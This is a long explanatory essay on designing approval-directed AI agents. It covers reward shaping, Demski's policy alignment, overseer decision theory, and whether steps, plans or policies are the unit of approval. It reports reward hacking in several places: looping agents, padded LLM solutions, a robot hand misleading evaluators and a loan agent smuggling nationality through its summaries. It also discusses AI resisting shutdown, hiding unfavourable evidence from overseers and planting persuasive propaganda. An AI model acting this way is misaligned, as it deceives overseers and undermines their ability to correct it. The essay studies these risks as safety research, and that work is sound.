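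He also worked on a remedy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) combines approval with a separate procedure for collecting feedback. It shows that, for a natural class of ways to corrupt the feedback, the resulting algorithms don't give the agent an incentive to tamper.

### Mistaking value for reward

Ngo's formula subtracts the value of the next state because an ordinary reinforcement learner can learn the wrong behaviour when the overseer's ratings are used directly as rewards. The delivery robot's correct ratings are 9 for handing over the parcel and 8.1 for waiting. Without the subtraction, handing it over earns 9 once, while waiting forever earns 8.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 81. The robot therefore never delivers the parcel, even though every rating is correct. With the subtraction, waiting earns 8.1 − 0.9 ×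 9 = 0, so the robot delivers the parcel.

The rating for waiting is high only because the robot can deliver the parcel afterwards. Adding up the ratings counts that future delivery again at each step, even if it never happens, so the robot treats being about to deliver as a goal in itself.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even a slight confusion of this kind can be enough. Its example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward *M* (here a number, not the overseer's ratings). At each step in the common state, the agent has only a small chance of moving to the intermediate one. There, it can stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state.

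Suppose the chance of moving on is 1 in 100 and *M* is 1,000. An agent that keeps heading for the goal takes an average of 102 steps per round and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the designer then mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of *M*/20, or 50, because it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there earns 50 per step under the mistaken reward, while one that continues to the goal earns only about 10.3. The agent therefore stays and loses 1 point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

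The proof covers any fixed mixture of true reward and long-run value, however small the share of value. If *M* is large enough and the chance of moving on is small enough, an agent that maximises the mixture will stay in the intermediate state forever. This happens because the agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily return to a state that is valuable only as a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues proved this only for their three-state example, but they expect similar problems in more complex environments.

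Several trained agents have behaved in this way. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, circled the destination without arriving. The boat in Shah's example kept circling and hitting the same targets because its designers had rewarded hitting them as a step towards finishing.

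A reward learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy describes a robot that should reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. The usual learning method assumes that people compare two paths only by the reward collected along them, so they should have no preference between paths that don't reach the treasure. A real person would probably prefer the one that ends closer. The method then gives reward for being close, which may give the robot a reason to stay nearby. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, the learned reward can be exactly the value function plus a constant.

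The advantage avoids the problem, at least when it is exact. For the delivery robot, the advantage of handing over the parcel is 9 − 9 = 0, and that of waiting is 8.1 − 9 = −0.9. The best action always scores 0, so the robot can't gain by waiting. But if a learned estimate wrongly gives 0.5 for handing over the parcel and 0.2 for waiting, a robot that picks the higher score still delivers, while one that maximises the discounted sum of the scores can get 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 by waiting forever.

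Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs, comparing agents that chose the highest-scoring action at each step with agents that added up the scores. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction predicted from the loops' totals. The agents that added up scores tended never to finish if some loop had a positive total, and tended to finish even when they should have kept going if every loop had a negative total. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the highest-scoring action, which is simpler and doesn't depend on the loops' totals.

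A similar failure occurs in language models that solve mathematical problems. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, scored each step of a solution with a second model, trained to count a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from there reached the right answer. The score therefore estimated the prospects of success from that step, but the training algorithm added up the scores as rewards. The model being trained learned to pad its solutions with pointless steps, some only a word or an emoji long. Its accuracy on a standard test fell from 24.9% to 11.2%. Training only on whether the final answer was correct instead raised accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%.

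Subtracting the next step's score from the current step's score brought accuracy back to 30.7%. This subtraction is close to Ngo's formula with γ set to 1, except that it uses the score of the step the model took next rather than that of the best available step. Nearly all the scores cancel when added up, so extra steps no longer increase the total.

The same correction helped in a recent experiment on agents that work through tasks with several images. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured progress by the share of subgoals an agent had completed with valid evidence. When they rewarded total progress at every step, the agent was rewarded repeatedly for the same subgoal. It fully completed 22.6% of tasks, fewer than the 23.8% completed by an agent with no reward for progress. An agent rewarded only for changes in progress completed 25.8%.

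## Whose forecast of consequences counts

Rating an action by its expected consequences requires a value judgment and a forecast. An engineer who approves of deleting a test has considered how much a missed fault would matter and how likely the deletion is to let one through. An AI agent could rely on the engineer for both, or it could adopt the engineer's values and make its own forecast.

### Two ways to use the overseer's values

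Abram Demski set out the choice in a 2018 post, *policy approval*, which he later renamed *Policy Alignment*. He imagines a robot that helps a perfectly rational human. The human has probabilities P_H and a utility function U_H, and the robot knows U_H exactly but has its own probabilities, P_R. A value-learning robot chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ P_R(*s*, if the robot takes *a*) × U_H(*s*)

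where the sum covers every possible state of the world *s*. Under policy alignment, the robot instead maximises

Σ P_H(*s*, if the robot takes *a*) × U_H(*s*)

The utilities are the same and only the probabilities differ. The full meaning of "the robot takes *a*" is "the robot takes *a* when it has evidence *e*", so the human is judging a rule for using evidence they may never have seen.

Demski based policy alignment on updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps choosing by its original beliefs, so that its earlier self would never object to its later decisions. A policy-aligned robot uses the human's beliefs in the same way. Demski considers the design similar but not identical to an approval-directed agent.

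### A plan that gains or loses 10

Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, and a safe option is worth 2 for certain. If the chance of success is *p*, the plan is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is more than 2 only if *p* is above 0.6. The overseer puts the chance at 0.3, which makes the plan worth −4. The AI puts it at 0.9, which makes the plan worth 8. A value-learning agent therefore carries out the plan, and a policy-aligned agent takes the safe option.

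If the AI's forecast is right, the policy-aligned agent gets 2 when it could have expected 8, a loss of 6. If the overseer's forecast is right, the value-learning agent can expect −4 when it could have had 2, also a loss of 6. The losses are equal because 0.6 is halfway between the two forecasts. In this case, it is better to follow the AI whenever its forecast is more likely to be right than the overseer's.

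If failure means a loss of 30 instead of 10, the plan is worth choosing only if its chance of success is above 0.8. It is worth 6 on the AI's forecast and −18 on the overseer's, so wrongly following the overseer loses 4 and wrongly following the AI loses 20. Following the AI is then better on average only if its forecast is the right one more than five times in six.

So far, the overseer has given no weight to the AI's confidence. Suppose they think there is a chance *t* that the AI's 0.9 is right, and otherwise keep to 0.3. Their estimate is then 0.3 + 0.6*t*, which is above 0.6 if *t* is above 0.5. In the original case, an overseer who trusts the AI that much would want it to go ahead, so a policy-aligned agent would carry out the plan too. The two designs differ only when the overseer trusts the AI's forecast less than this, and which one does better depends on whether the distrust is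 justified.

### Reasons to keep the human's beliefs

Demski gives a similar example. An AI system predicts that a plan will do a lot of good, people expect it to do a lot of harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. The value-learning system goes ahead, which Demski thinks is wrong. He concedes that such a system might have prevented the situation, because it would have learned that people want to be involved in big decisions.

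Part of Demski's case concerns trust. Even if an AI system's forecasts were perfect, people who couldn't see why they were right might reasonably consider the system overconfident and want to shut it down. A value-learning system that was sure of its plan could resist them. A policy-aligned system would stop if it predicted that people wanted it to, as in Christiano's argument about shutdown, though Demski doesn't claim that it would always predict this.

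Another reason is that an AI system may be unable to tell a person's beliefs from their values. Someone who values the plan at −4 and success at 10 might give the plan a 0.3 chance of success and value failure at −10, or give it a 0.9 chance and value failure at −130. Both 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 130 equal −4. A value learner that uses its own estimate of 0.9 would carry out the plan in the first case and refuse in the second. In this example, it could distinguish the cases by offering the person bets on whether the plan will succeed. But the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that some different pairs of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choices in every situation. A policy-aligned system needs only the combination of beliefs and values, so it never has to separate them.

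*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also avoids separating a person's beliefs from their preferences over outcomes. In its example, an online shop must decide whether to refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it. The AI learns how much a person values each act directly from their choices, without separately learning what they believe, such as whether the customer is lying. This makes learning easier, but the AI may also learn the person's mistakes. If a manager wrongly believes that most customers lie, an AI that learned from the manager's choices would probably ask for too many products back.

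A commenter on Demski's post thought the distinction was still worth keeping, because new information changes probabilities but shouldn't change an ideal utility function. If someone likes the plan more after hearing that ten similar ones succeeded, their reluctance probably came from their beliefs rather than their preferences. This gives a value learner some practical evidence, even if choices alone can't always separate the two.

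### Wasting what the AI knows

The most common objection in the comments was that an AI system is useful largely because it knows things its user doesn't. One commenter imagined an AI that has worked out the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how, and argued that it should buy the ticket even though the user would object. Another didn't want a helper limited to the user's existing guesses, because the point of having one was that it could "achieve outcomes I can't foresee".

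Demski replied that the user's opinion of the AI matters in the lottery case. A user who thinks the AI is reliable about lottery numbers would want it to follow the rule "buy a ticket when you know the numbers", so a policy-aligned AI would buy one. A user with good reason to think it unreliable wouldn't want it to act on such beliefs. This answers the objection when the user's trust is accurate, but a user who wrongly distrusts an AI that does know the numbers still misses the prize.

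He also pointed out that a policy-aligned AI could search far more plans than a person could and compare them using the person's own probabilities and utilities. If the person trusts a forecasting algorithm more than their own judgment, the AI could run it and use the results.

A commenter raised a problem with having the AI report what it finds. A person may approve of "tell me the right answer" but think that any particular answer is probably wrong, so an AI that evaluates each answer by the person's beliefs may not give the correct one. Designers could let the AI treat "tell me the right answer" as a single action, but then it isn't clear why "do the right thing" shouldn't also count as one, which would bring back the powerful optimisation that policy alignment was meant to avoid. Demski's wording partly avoids the problem because the person judges a rule for using evidence, and could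 approve of "report whatever the solver finds" without approving of each answer in advance. The person would still need to trust the solver, and Demski accepts that people can be wrong about which programs to trust.

The AI also needs its own beliefs to predict what the human believes and wants. Demski thinks this use of them is less dangerous, because an AI that knows people strongly disagree with its plan won't carry it out. It could still go wrong by misjudging what they think.

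As a compromise, one commenter proposed that the AI use its own forecasts but ask for clarification when its choice differs too much from what the human would want. It would ask before going ahead with the plan, for example. This works if there is time to ask and the overseer can understand the answer.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions other possible rules, such as deferring to a human's beliefs when the human is more likely to be correct. That rule ignores the stakes. If failure means a loss of 30 and the AI's forecast has a two-in-three chance of being the right one, the AI would not defer, even though the safe option is better until that chance reaches five in six.

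### If the AI shares its evidence first

The two designs may agree if the AI first tells the overseer why it is so confident. The overseer's initial probability of success, 0.3, corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the plan will succeed than if it will fail. A factor above 3.5 raises the overseer's probability past 0.6, which is enough to prefer the plan, while matching the AI's 0.9 would take a factor of 21.

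However, the AI may pick its evidence to persuade. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) models this with a human who asks a superintelligent system a question. The system gives an answer and arguments meant to make that answer seem more likely, and the human then picks the answer they find most probable.

How much an overseer should update on evidence from an AI depends on how the AI selected it. Suppose a pilot test has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the plan would succeed, and a 10% chance if it would fail. One favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the overseer's estimate that the plan would succeed from 0.3 to 0.79, so the plan seems worth about 5.9. But if the AI ran ten independent pilots and shows only a favourable one, there was a 65% chance of getting at least one such result even if the plan would fail. The likelihood ratio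 is then about 1.5, the estimate should rise only to 0.40, and the plan is worth about −2.1, but an overseer who doesn't know about the other nine pilots would approve it.

A commenter on Demski's post raised the related worry that if an explanation changes what the human believes, the AI is following something it can influence. An approval-directed agent should not hide the nine pilots if it predicts that the overseer would object to hiding them, but a system that simply seeks a high rating does not have that reason to disclose them.

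Even honest information can do harm if the overseer misuses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the effect of an AI's information as the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from it, minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty exceeds the gain, the person does worse with the AI's help than alone. Suppose an overseer starts at a probability of 0.5 and reads a market survey with a Bayes factor of 1.4. This raises the probability to 0.58, where the plan is worth about 1.7 and the safe option is still better. The AI then reports that it also favours the plan, but it is relying on the same survey. If the overseer counts the survey again, they reach 0.66, think the plan is worth about 3.2, and approve it by mistake.

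The overseer may also ignore good evidence. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an AI assistant infers a person's biased beliefs and weighs the benefit of advising them against the downside of interrupting. The people in the paper's model tend to accept direct advice when they are unsure but rely on their own judgment when they are confident. An overseer who is very sure of the 0.3 forecast may therefore keep refusing the plan whatever the AI shows them.

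*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has almost no effect on their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. An AI that used the person's beliefs would help, while one that combined their wish for good health with accurate medical knowledge would not. Telling them about the risks first seems better than either, and if they believe the warning, they would stop wanting to smoke. If they don't believe it, the AI still has to choose between respecting a mistaken wish and overriding it.

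### The overseer's decision theory

One of Demski's examples involves Omega, an imaginary being that can predict the AI's choices. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the money, and $10 otherwise. The AI can then take half or all of it. The AI starts with a database of theorems that includes a proof of what Omega does, so it already knows how much is in the box.

A value-learning AI takes everything, because half of a known amount is always less than all of it, and so it gets $10. The human doesn't know the amount. They may expect $500 from an AI that takes half and $10 from one that takes everything, in which case a policy-aligned AI takes half and gets $500. (Demski actually wrote that this AI might well take "all", but the argument needs "half", and a commenter asked whether he had meant that.)

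One commenter replied that the value-learning AI is just bad at maximising utility. Another thought that with a good decision theory it would also get the $500, as long as it didn't start out with the proof. Demski agreed, but said it is hard to remove such knowledge from an AI's starting beliefs while leaving enough for it to understand the problem.

The example also depends on how the human reasons. A human who thinks that the money is already in the box, so taking all of it is better whatever the amount, would want the AI to take everything. Demski's formula allows for this, since it can use the human's beliefs about what the AI's choice *causes* if that is how the human reasons. A policy-aligned AI therefore adopts the human's decision theory as well as their forecasts.

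Decision theorists have long disagreed about such cases. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence of what is in the closed box, so if the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Since the choice can't change the contents, taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

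An approval-directed agent involves two decision theories. The agent uses one to find the action with the highest expected rating, and the overseer uses the other to work out how good each action is. Oesterheld (2019) proved in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that which theory prevails depends on what the overseer bases the rating on.

If the overseer sees how much money the agent made in Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory determines its choice. The overseer bases the rating only on the money and, having seen it, learns nothing more from the agent's choice. An agent that uses causal decision theory therefore takes both boxes, even if its overseer believes in taking one.

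If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential overseer rates taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. The agent's choice causes the rating, so even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer rates taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one, so even an evidential agent takes both.

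A causal overseer who sees the agent take one box would agree that it has probably just made $1 million. But rating it accordingly would teach it to take one box, which the overseer considers irrational. To get the behaviour they want, they have to give ratings that differ from what they think the agent earned.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to guide the agent should have the overseer rate each action before learning anything new about the world. These ratings would be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and its results, the designers need to make the overseer's decision theory agree with the agent's. The proof covers single decisions and assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

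The timing of the rating also matters in Demski's cases, where the overseer knows less. Suppose the overseer rates the plan only after seeing whether it worked, giving +10 or −10. An AI that puts the chance of success at 0.9 expects a rating of 8 and carries out the plan. If the overseer instead rates the plan before it is carried out, they give it −4 and the AI takes the safe option. Waiting for results therefore lets the AI use its own forecast.

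### Wrong beliefs about what the AI did

Waiting for results helps only if the overseer sees them correctly. In an early experiment, evaluators trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and rated it highly.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting such ratings based on what the evaluator believed. If developers know the evaluator thought the hand was grasping the ball, they can treat the high rating as praise for grasping and reward actual grasping instead.

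In their model, a person judges behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The true value of a trajectory is

Σ (how far each feature is present) × (how much the person likes it)

The person's rating uses the same formula, but with how much of each feature they *believe* is present. If developers know the person's beliefs and ratings, they can try to solve for how much the person likes each feature, then apply those values to what really happened.

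Suppose the features are grasping the ball and moving smoothly. An evaluator gives a score of 12 to a video in which they believe the hand does both, and 2 to one in which they believe it only moves smoothly. Smooth movement must therefore be worth 2 and grasping 10. If the hand in the first video moved smoothly but never touched the ball, that video's true value is 2.

The method can't always give an answer. If the evaluator believes both features are present in every video, the developers learn only that the two together are worth 12. A smooth movement that misses the ball could then be worth 2, 10 or anything else. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

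John Wentworth gives an example of such a gap in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't draw attention to it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally. An AI that modelled the person's beliefs would not conclude that they are indifferent to genocide. To learn how much they object to genocide, the AI would need their opinion of a case in which they knew one was happening.

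Lang and Forré's approach requires separating beliefs from values, which Demski hoped to avoid. It also assumes that developers know what the evaluator believes. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell whether a high rating for a hand in front of the ball came from someone who thought it was grasping the ball or someone who wanted it there. Since nobody has a full list of the features people care about, Lang and Forré suggest using a broader model that can represent every set of values and ratings the true model could. They propose building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

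### An overseer who imagines the rest of the novel

Ngo pointed out that an overseer who rates actions before seeing the results may still be misled by their own forecast. In his example, developers train an AI system to write bestselling novels. It writes one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each before seeing the next, so that the AI has no reason to plan a long manipulation. The AI nevertheless plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda.

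To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is slightly persuaded by it, and gives the first paragraph a higher rating. Training then reinforces the planning that produced that paragraph.

The overseer might try to predict only that there will be propaganda, without imagining the words. Ngo replied that the propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell, so the overseer would have to analyse it. An overseer who can't foresee such details can't reward plans that depend on them. For example, to approve of making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it, they would have to know what the bolt is for. Ngo thinks engineering generally needs more precise forecasts than persuasion does, so an overseer who could guide an agent's engineering could probably also imagine its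 propaganda well enough to be influenced by it.

The argument only partly holds. An editor can judge an opening chapter from experience of what sells, without imagining every later page. An engineer can approve of making a bolt after checking the drawing that calls for it, though the drawing and its explanation give the AI another way to influence the engineer. Persuading the overseer also isn't enough to change the rating. An overseer who is estimating sales can become fonder of AI without raising the estimate.

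Ngo's argument is more convincing when a machine makes the forecast. He suggests that the overseer might run another copy of the simulation to see how the novel turns out. The overseer would then read the AI's actual words, and the propaganda could affect them as much as the finished book would. Experiments in which evaluators see simulated consequences before giving a rating could carry the same risk.

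## Steps, plans, policies and trajectories as units of approval

The overseer in Ngo's example rates the novel one paragraph at a time, so they have to imagine the rest. They could instead judge an outline, the instructions the AI will follow as it writes, or the finished book. Similarly, the engineer whose agent deletes slow tests could approve each deletion (a step), a list of deletions in advance (a plan), a rule for choosing them (a policy), or the complete record of the agent's actions (a trajectory).

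### What the overseer sees

Suppose the agent wants to delete 300 tests.

| Unit | What the engineer sees | What stays hidden | Work of judging | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | One deletion and the reason for it | Later deletions | A short decision, 300 times | Deletions that do harm only in combination |
| Plan | All 300 deletions, before the agent starts | How the agent will react to surprises | One long review | A bad deletion deep in the list, or a plan that is merely persuasive |
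| Policy | The rule for choosing deletions | The tests the rule will pick out | Little reading, but many cases to imagine | Cases nobody thought of |
| Trajectory | Everything the agent did, and the tests that remain | Faults that haven't appeared yet | Reading the whole record | Damage the agent has already done |

At two minutes each, 300 separate decisions take ten hours. Reading a list may be quicker, but the list contains 44,850 pairs of tests, and any pair could be the only two that check a certain feature. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano suggested that a debate between two AI systems could reduce this work. The plan's critic can choose any line of attack, so if the one it chooses fails, that suggests the others would have failed too. The engineer might then have to check only the pair the critic picks as the worst. Christiano calls it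 an open question whether such debates favour true answers over answers that are easy to defend.

The engineer can also review only the plans that the agent writes out. Byrnes points out in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that an AI system may form its plans in terms no person can read.

A policy can be short and still hard to judge. "Delete any test that takes over a minute and hasn't failed for two years" is easy to read, but the engineer may not realize it would delete a test that guards against a rare and expensive fault. A rule that depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a test covers 1,024 kinds of test.

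An overseer needs less imagination to judge a trajectory, because everything in it has already happened. But by then faults may have reached customers, and the agent's early actions may have made its later ones harder to evaluate. In the same interview, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can understand. People can build it and see whether it works, or they can refuse and give up every good design they don't understand. An overseer who approves plans only when they understand them has to refuse. Judging the trajectory instead would let the overseer evaluate the design by its results, but people would have to build and run the accelerator first.

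### How large a step should be

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could act on. A script that deletes 50 tests and then reports back is therefore one step, but if the agent sees the result of each deletion before choosing the next, the same deletions are 50 steps. They suspect that several steps are usually harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the agent can react differently to each response. If each response can take one of two forms, the tenth deletion can follow any of 512 sequences of responses.

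The training method MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. For example, an agent that writes code can recognise the expected test cases and just return the expected answers. The MONA paper therefore recommends using the largest step that the designers can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable damage on its own. Many systems have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. A very capable agent might need much shorter steps, and nobody knows how short.

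Steps can also be too small. An engineer who approved a change line by line would understand its purpose less well than one who read the whole change. Oesterheld notes that people usually can't evaluate a single action without knowing how the agent will handle the situations that follow. Suppose the agent proposes deleting a slow test and intends to write a faster replacement afterwards. The deletion is worth 6 if the replacement follows and −4 if it doesn't. An engineer who gives the replacement a 50% chance values the deletion at 1, and one who gives it a 30% chance values it at −1.

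The engineer could avoid forecasting the agent's behaviour by asking whether the deletion would help if they had to finish the job themselves. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest ways to give approval, but also the most restrictive. An engineer who couldn't write the replacement would reject the deletion even if the agent could write it easily. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to assume the agent will finish the job.

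Designers can also keep the step as it is and have training count the rewards from a fixed number of later steps. Under discounting with a factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for about 12% of its value, while with a horizon of three steps it counts for nothing. Distant rewards still have an indirect effect, because they influence what the agent learns to do at later steps, which affects the rewards within the horizon.

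### Searching over actions or over sequences

Plan approval becomes riskier when a program searches for the plan with the highest rating. Some plans would get a high rating only because their descriptions mislead or manipulate the person reading them. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* summarises Christiano's answer, which is that an approval-directed program searches over single actions for a next action the overseer approves of. If the overseer rated whole sequences of actions instead, the program would look for the most impressive sequence, including ones that worked by brainwashing the overseer.

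Approving single actions rather than whole sequences helps partly because the agent has far fewer options to search. If it has ten possible actions at each of six steps, a search over actions compares 60 options, while a search over sequences compares a million. Suppose one option in 100,000 would fool the overseer. The search over sequences will include about ten of these, while the search over actions has about a 0.06% chance of including any.

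The search over actions also blocks sequences whose first action is rated poorly. Suppose a two-step sequence would get a rating of 9 as a whole, but its first action gets only 3 and another available action gets 6. The agent takes the action rated 6 and never starts the sequence. This is useful when the sequence is manipulative, but it also makes the agent miss excellent plans whose first step looks strange. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for MONA. They think it would have been very unlikely to produce AlphaGo's "Move 37", a Go move that looked like a blunder to top players when the program made it.

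Rice adds that a series of actions could still end in manipulation if the overseer approved of each one. The protection also depends on what counts as a single action, and Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as one. Carrying that out takes many smaller choices, so an agent that looks for the best way to do it is searching over sequences again. Even a 500-word message is a single step by the definition in MONA, and there are vastly more possible messages of that length than sequences in the example above. Searching over actions is therefore much safer when each action is small and simple.

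### When a good policy demands an unwelcome act

An overseer can approve of a policy and still object to something it requires. *Time Inconsistency* (Mankiw 2006) gives the example of governments that announce they will never negotiate over hostages in order to discourage kidnapping. Once kidnappers have taken someone, however, a government has a strong reason to make a concession.

Suppose an AI agent deals with criminals who lock a firm's files and demand money. Paying costs $1 million, and losing the files costs $5 million. An overseer who judges a single payment at the time of the attack approves it, because it saves $4 million. If criminals know that the firm pays, they attack three times a year, which costs the firm $3 million a year. If they know that it never pays, they attack once every five years, which costs the firm an average of $1 million a year. The overseer should prefer the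 policy of refusing, although each refusal costs more than paying would.

This works only if the criminals believe the policy. If they kept attacking three times a year, refusing would cost $15 million. Refusing is the cheaper policy only if it brings attacks below 0.6 a year. Mankiw concludes that policymakers can sometimes do better by giving up their discretion. If an agent needs fresh approval for each act, the overseer keeps that discretion, and criminals can guess what the overseer will approve when the files are locked.

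A far-sighted overseer might refuse because paying would encourage later attacks. But foresight doesn't always solve the problem, as Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, but would protect any houses already there. People expect this, so they build. Dams and levees may then be the best choice even if the government correctly considers every later consequence, because it is too late to influence the decision to build. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes the same point about compensating flood victims. Compensation looks right after a flood, which makes it hard for anyone to believe a promise of no bailouts.

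Random audits create a similar conflict. Suppose a supplier can gain $1,000 by padding an invoice but loses $20,000 if an audit catches it. Padding is worthwhile only if the chance of an audit is below 5%. An agent that audits 10% of invoices at random therefore deters every supplier who understands the odds, and its audits find nothing. An overseer who judged each audit separately would see two hours of work with almost no chance of finding a fault, and would probably cancel it, even though enough cancellations would make padding worthwhile again.

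Act approval also has trouble producing random behaviour. If the overseer rates skipping an audit at 0.6 and carrying it out at 0.4, an agent that takes the highest-rated action never audits. The overseer would have to approve "draw a number and audit one invoice in ten" as a single action, and not reconsider after the draw. Kydland and Prescott note that a random strategy can be best against people who respond to it, but is unnecessary in a "game against nature", where the other side doesn't react.

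That assumes the decision-maker can remember earlier choices. Oesterheld mentions a puzzle about an absent-minded driver, who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether the current one is the first. In the usual version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Always leaving gives 0 and always driving on gives 1. Driving on with a probability of 2/3 at each exit gives

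2/3 × 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 ≈ 1.33

If the overseer rates one act above the other whenever the driver sees an exit, an agent that follows the ratings can get a payoff of at most 1. An overseer who approved policies could choose a mixture of the two acts that does better on average.

### Holding to the policy or judging afresh

In philosophy, resolute choice means keeping to a plan that was worth adopting even though another act now suits one's preferences better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a defence of it by David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. They hold that a rational person deliberates in the way that serves them best, which may not be to always choose the best act.

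Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, before you would drink. If you always decide afresh at each step, you know that you won't drink, so you can't form the intention and you get nothing. A resolute person forms the intention, gets the money and drinks. Many philosophers find it absurd to drink at that point, because you already have the money and the toxin will only make you ill.

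People who expect to abandon a plan may pay an outsider to carry it out. McClennen's *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012) argues that this can be wasteful, because they would do better, whatever happens, by carrying it out themselves. An AI agent could be the outsider for the firm that refuses ransoms. The overseer would approve the policy in advance, and the agent would apply it when a ransom is demanded.

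The agent would then have to ignore an overseer who begged it to pay. This conflicts with Christiano's argument about shutdown. Designers could make the commitment cover only ransom payments, so that the overseer could still shut the agent down. But criminals might then expect the overseer to shut it down and pay the ransom.

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about acts and rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains that utilitarians can evaluate laws and policies, as well as actions, by their results. Act consequentialists judge each act by its own results, while rule consequentialists choose rules by their results and then judge acts by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early statement of the rule-based view from George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that "our practice must be always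 shaped immediately by the rule".

Critics call this rule worship. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* sets out a related complaint, that only good results matter under the theory, yet it sometimes requires acts that don't produce the best ones. Defenders of the theory could add an exception wherever breaking a rule would do more good, but the theory would then recommend the same acts as act consequentialism. Such an exception can also undermine a rule like the ransom policy, because "never pay, unless paying is cheaper" means paying every time, and the criminals would know it.

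Some exceptions do no such damage. If a piece of software attacks firms at random, whether or not they pay, refusing to pay deters nobody, and the overseer loses nothing by judging the case afresh. Likewise, if the engineer has approved a rule for deleting slow tests and notices that it is about to remove an important one, there is no reason to stick to it, because the rule doesn't affect how the tests behave.

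Holding to a policy can make sense even when nobody else responds to it, if the overseer's judgment is likely to be worse when the time comes to act. People tend to give extra weight to immediate rewards, so an engineer who wants full testing before every release may still approve of skipping it whenever a release is due. The earlier judgment is better here because the engineer made it without deadline pressure, even though they know more on release day.

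Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, looks for a middle position. People benefit from habits about when to reconsider a plan because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others. Bratman would judge these habits by their results, with restrictions meant to avoid a version of rule worship. An overseer could approve a policy and the conditions for reopening it. Under a policy of refusing ransoms, for example, the agent might ask again if a demand threatened someone's life, but not if the locked files turned out to be valuable. This is probably better than a rule with no exceptions, though it gives criminals a reason to threaten lives.

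### Policies that separate approvals hide

An overseer can also approve of every act and object to the policy behind them. This can happen without harm building up gradually, and two acts may be enough to show it. Farquhar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. In one case, a Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described this in its summary as a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the agent warned in its new summary that the applicant had very little money left over.

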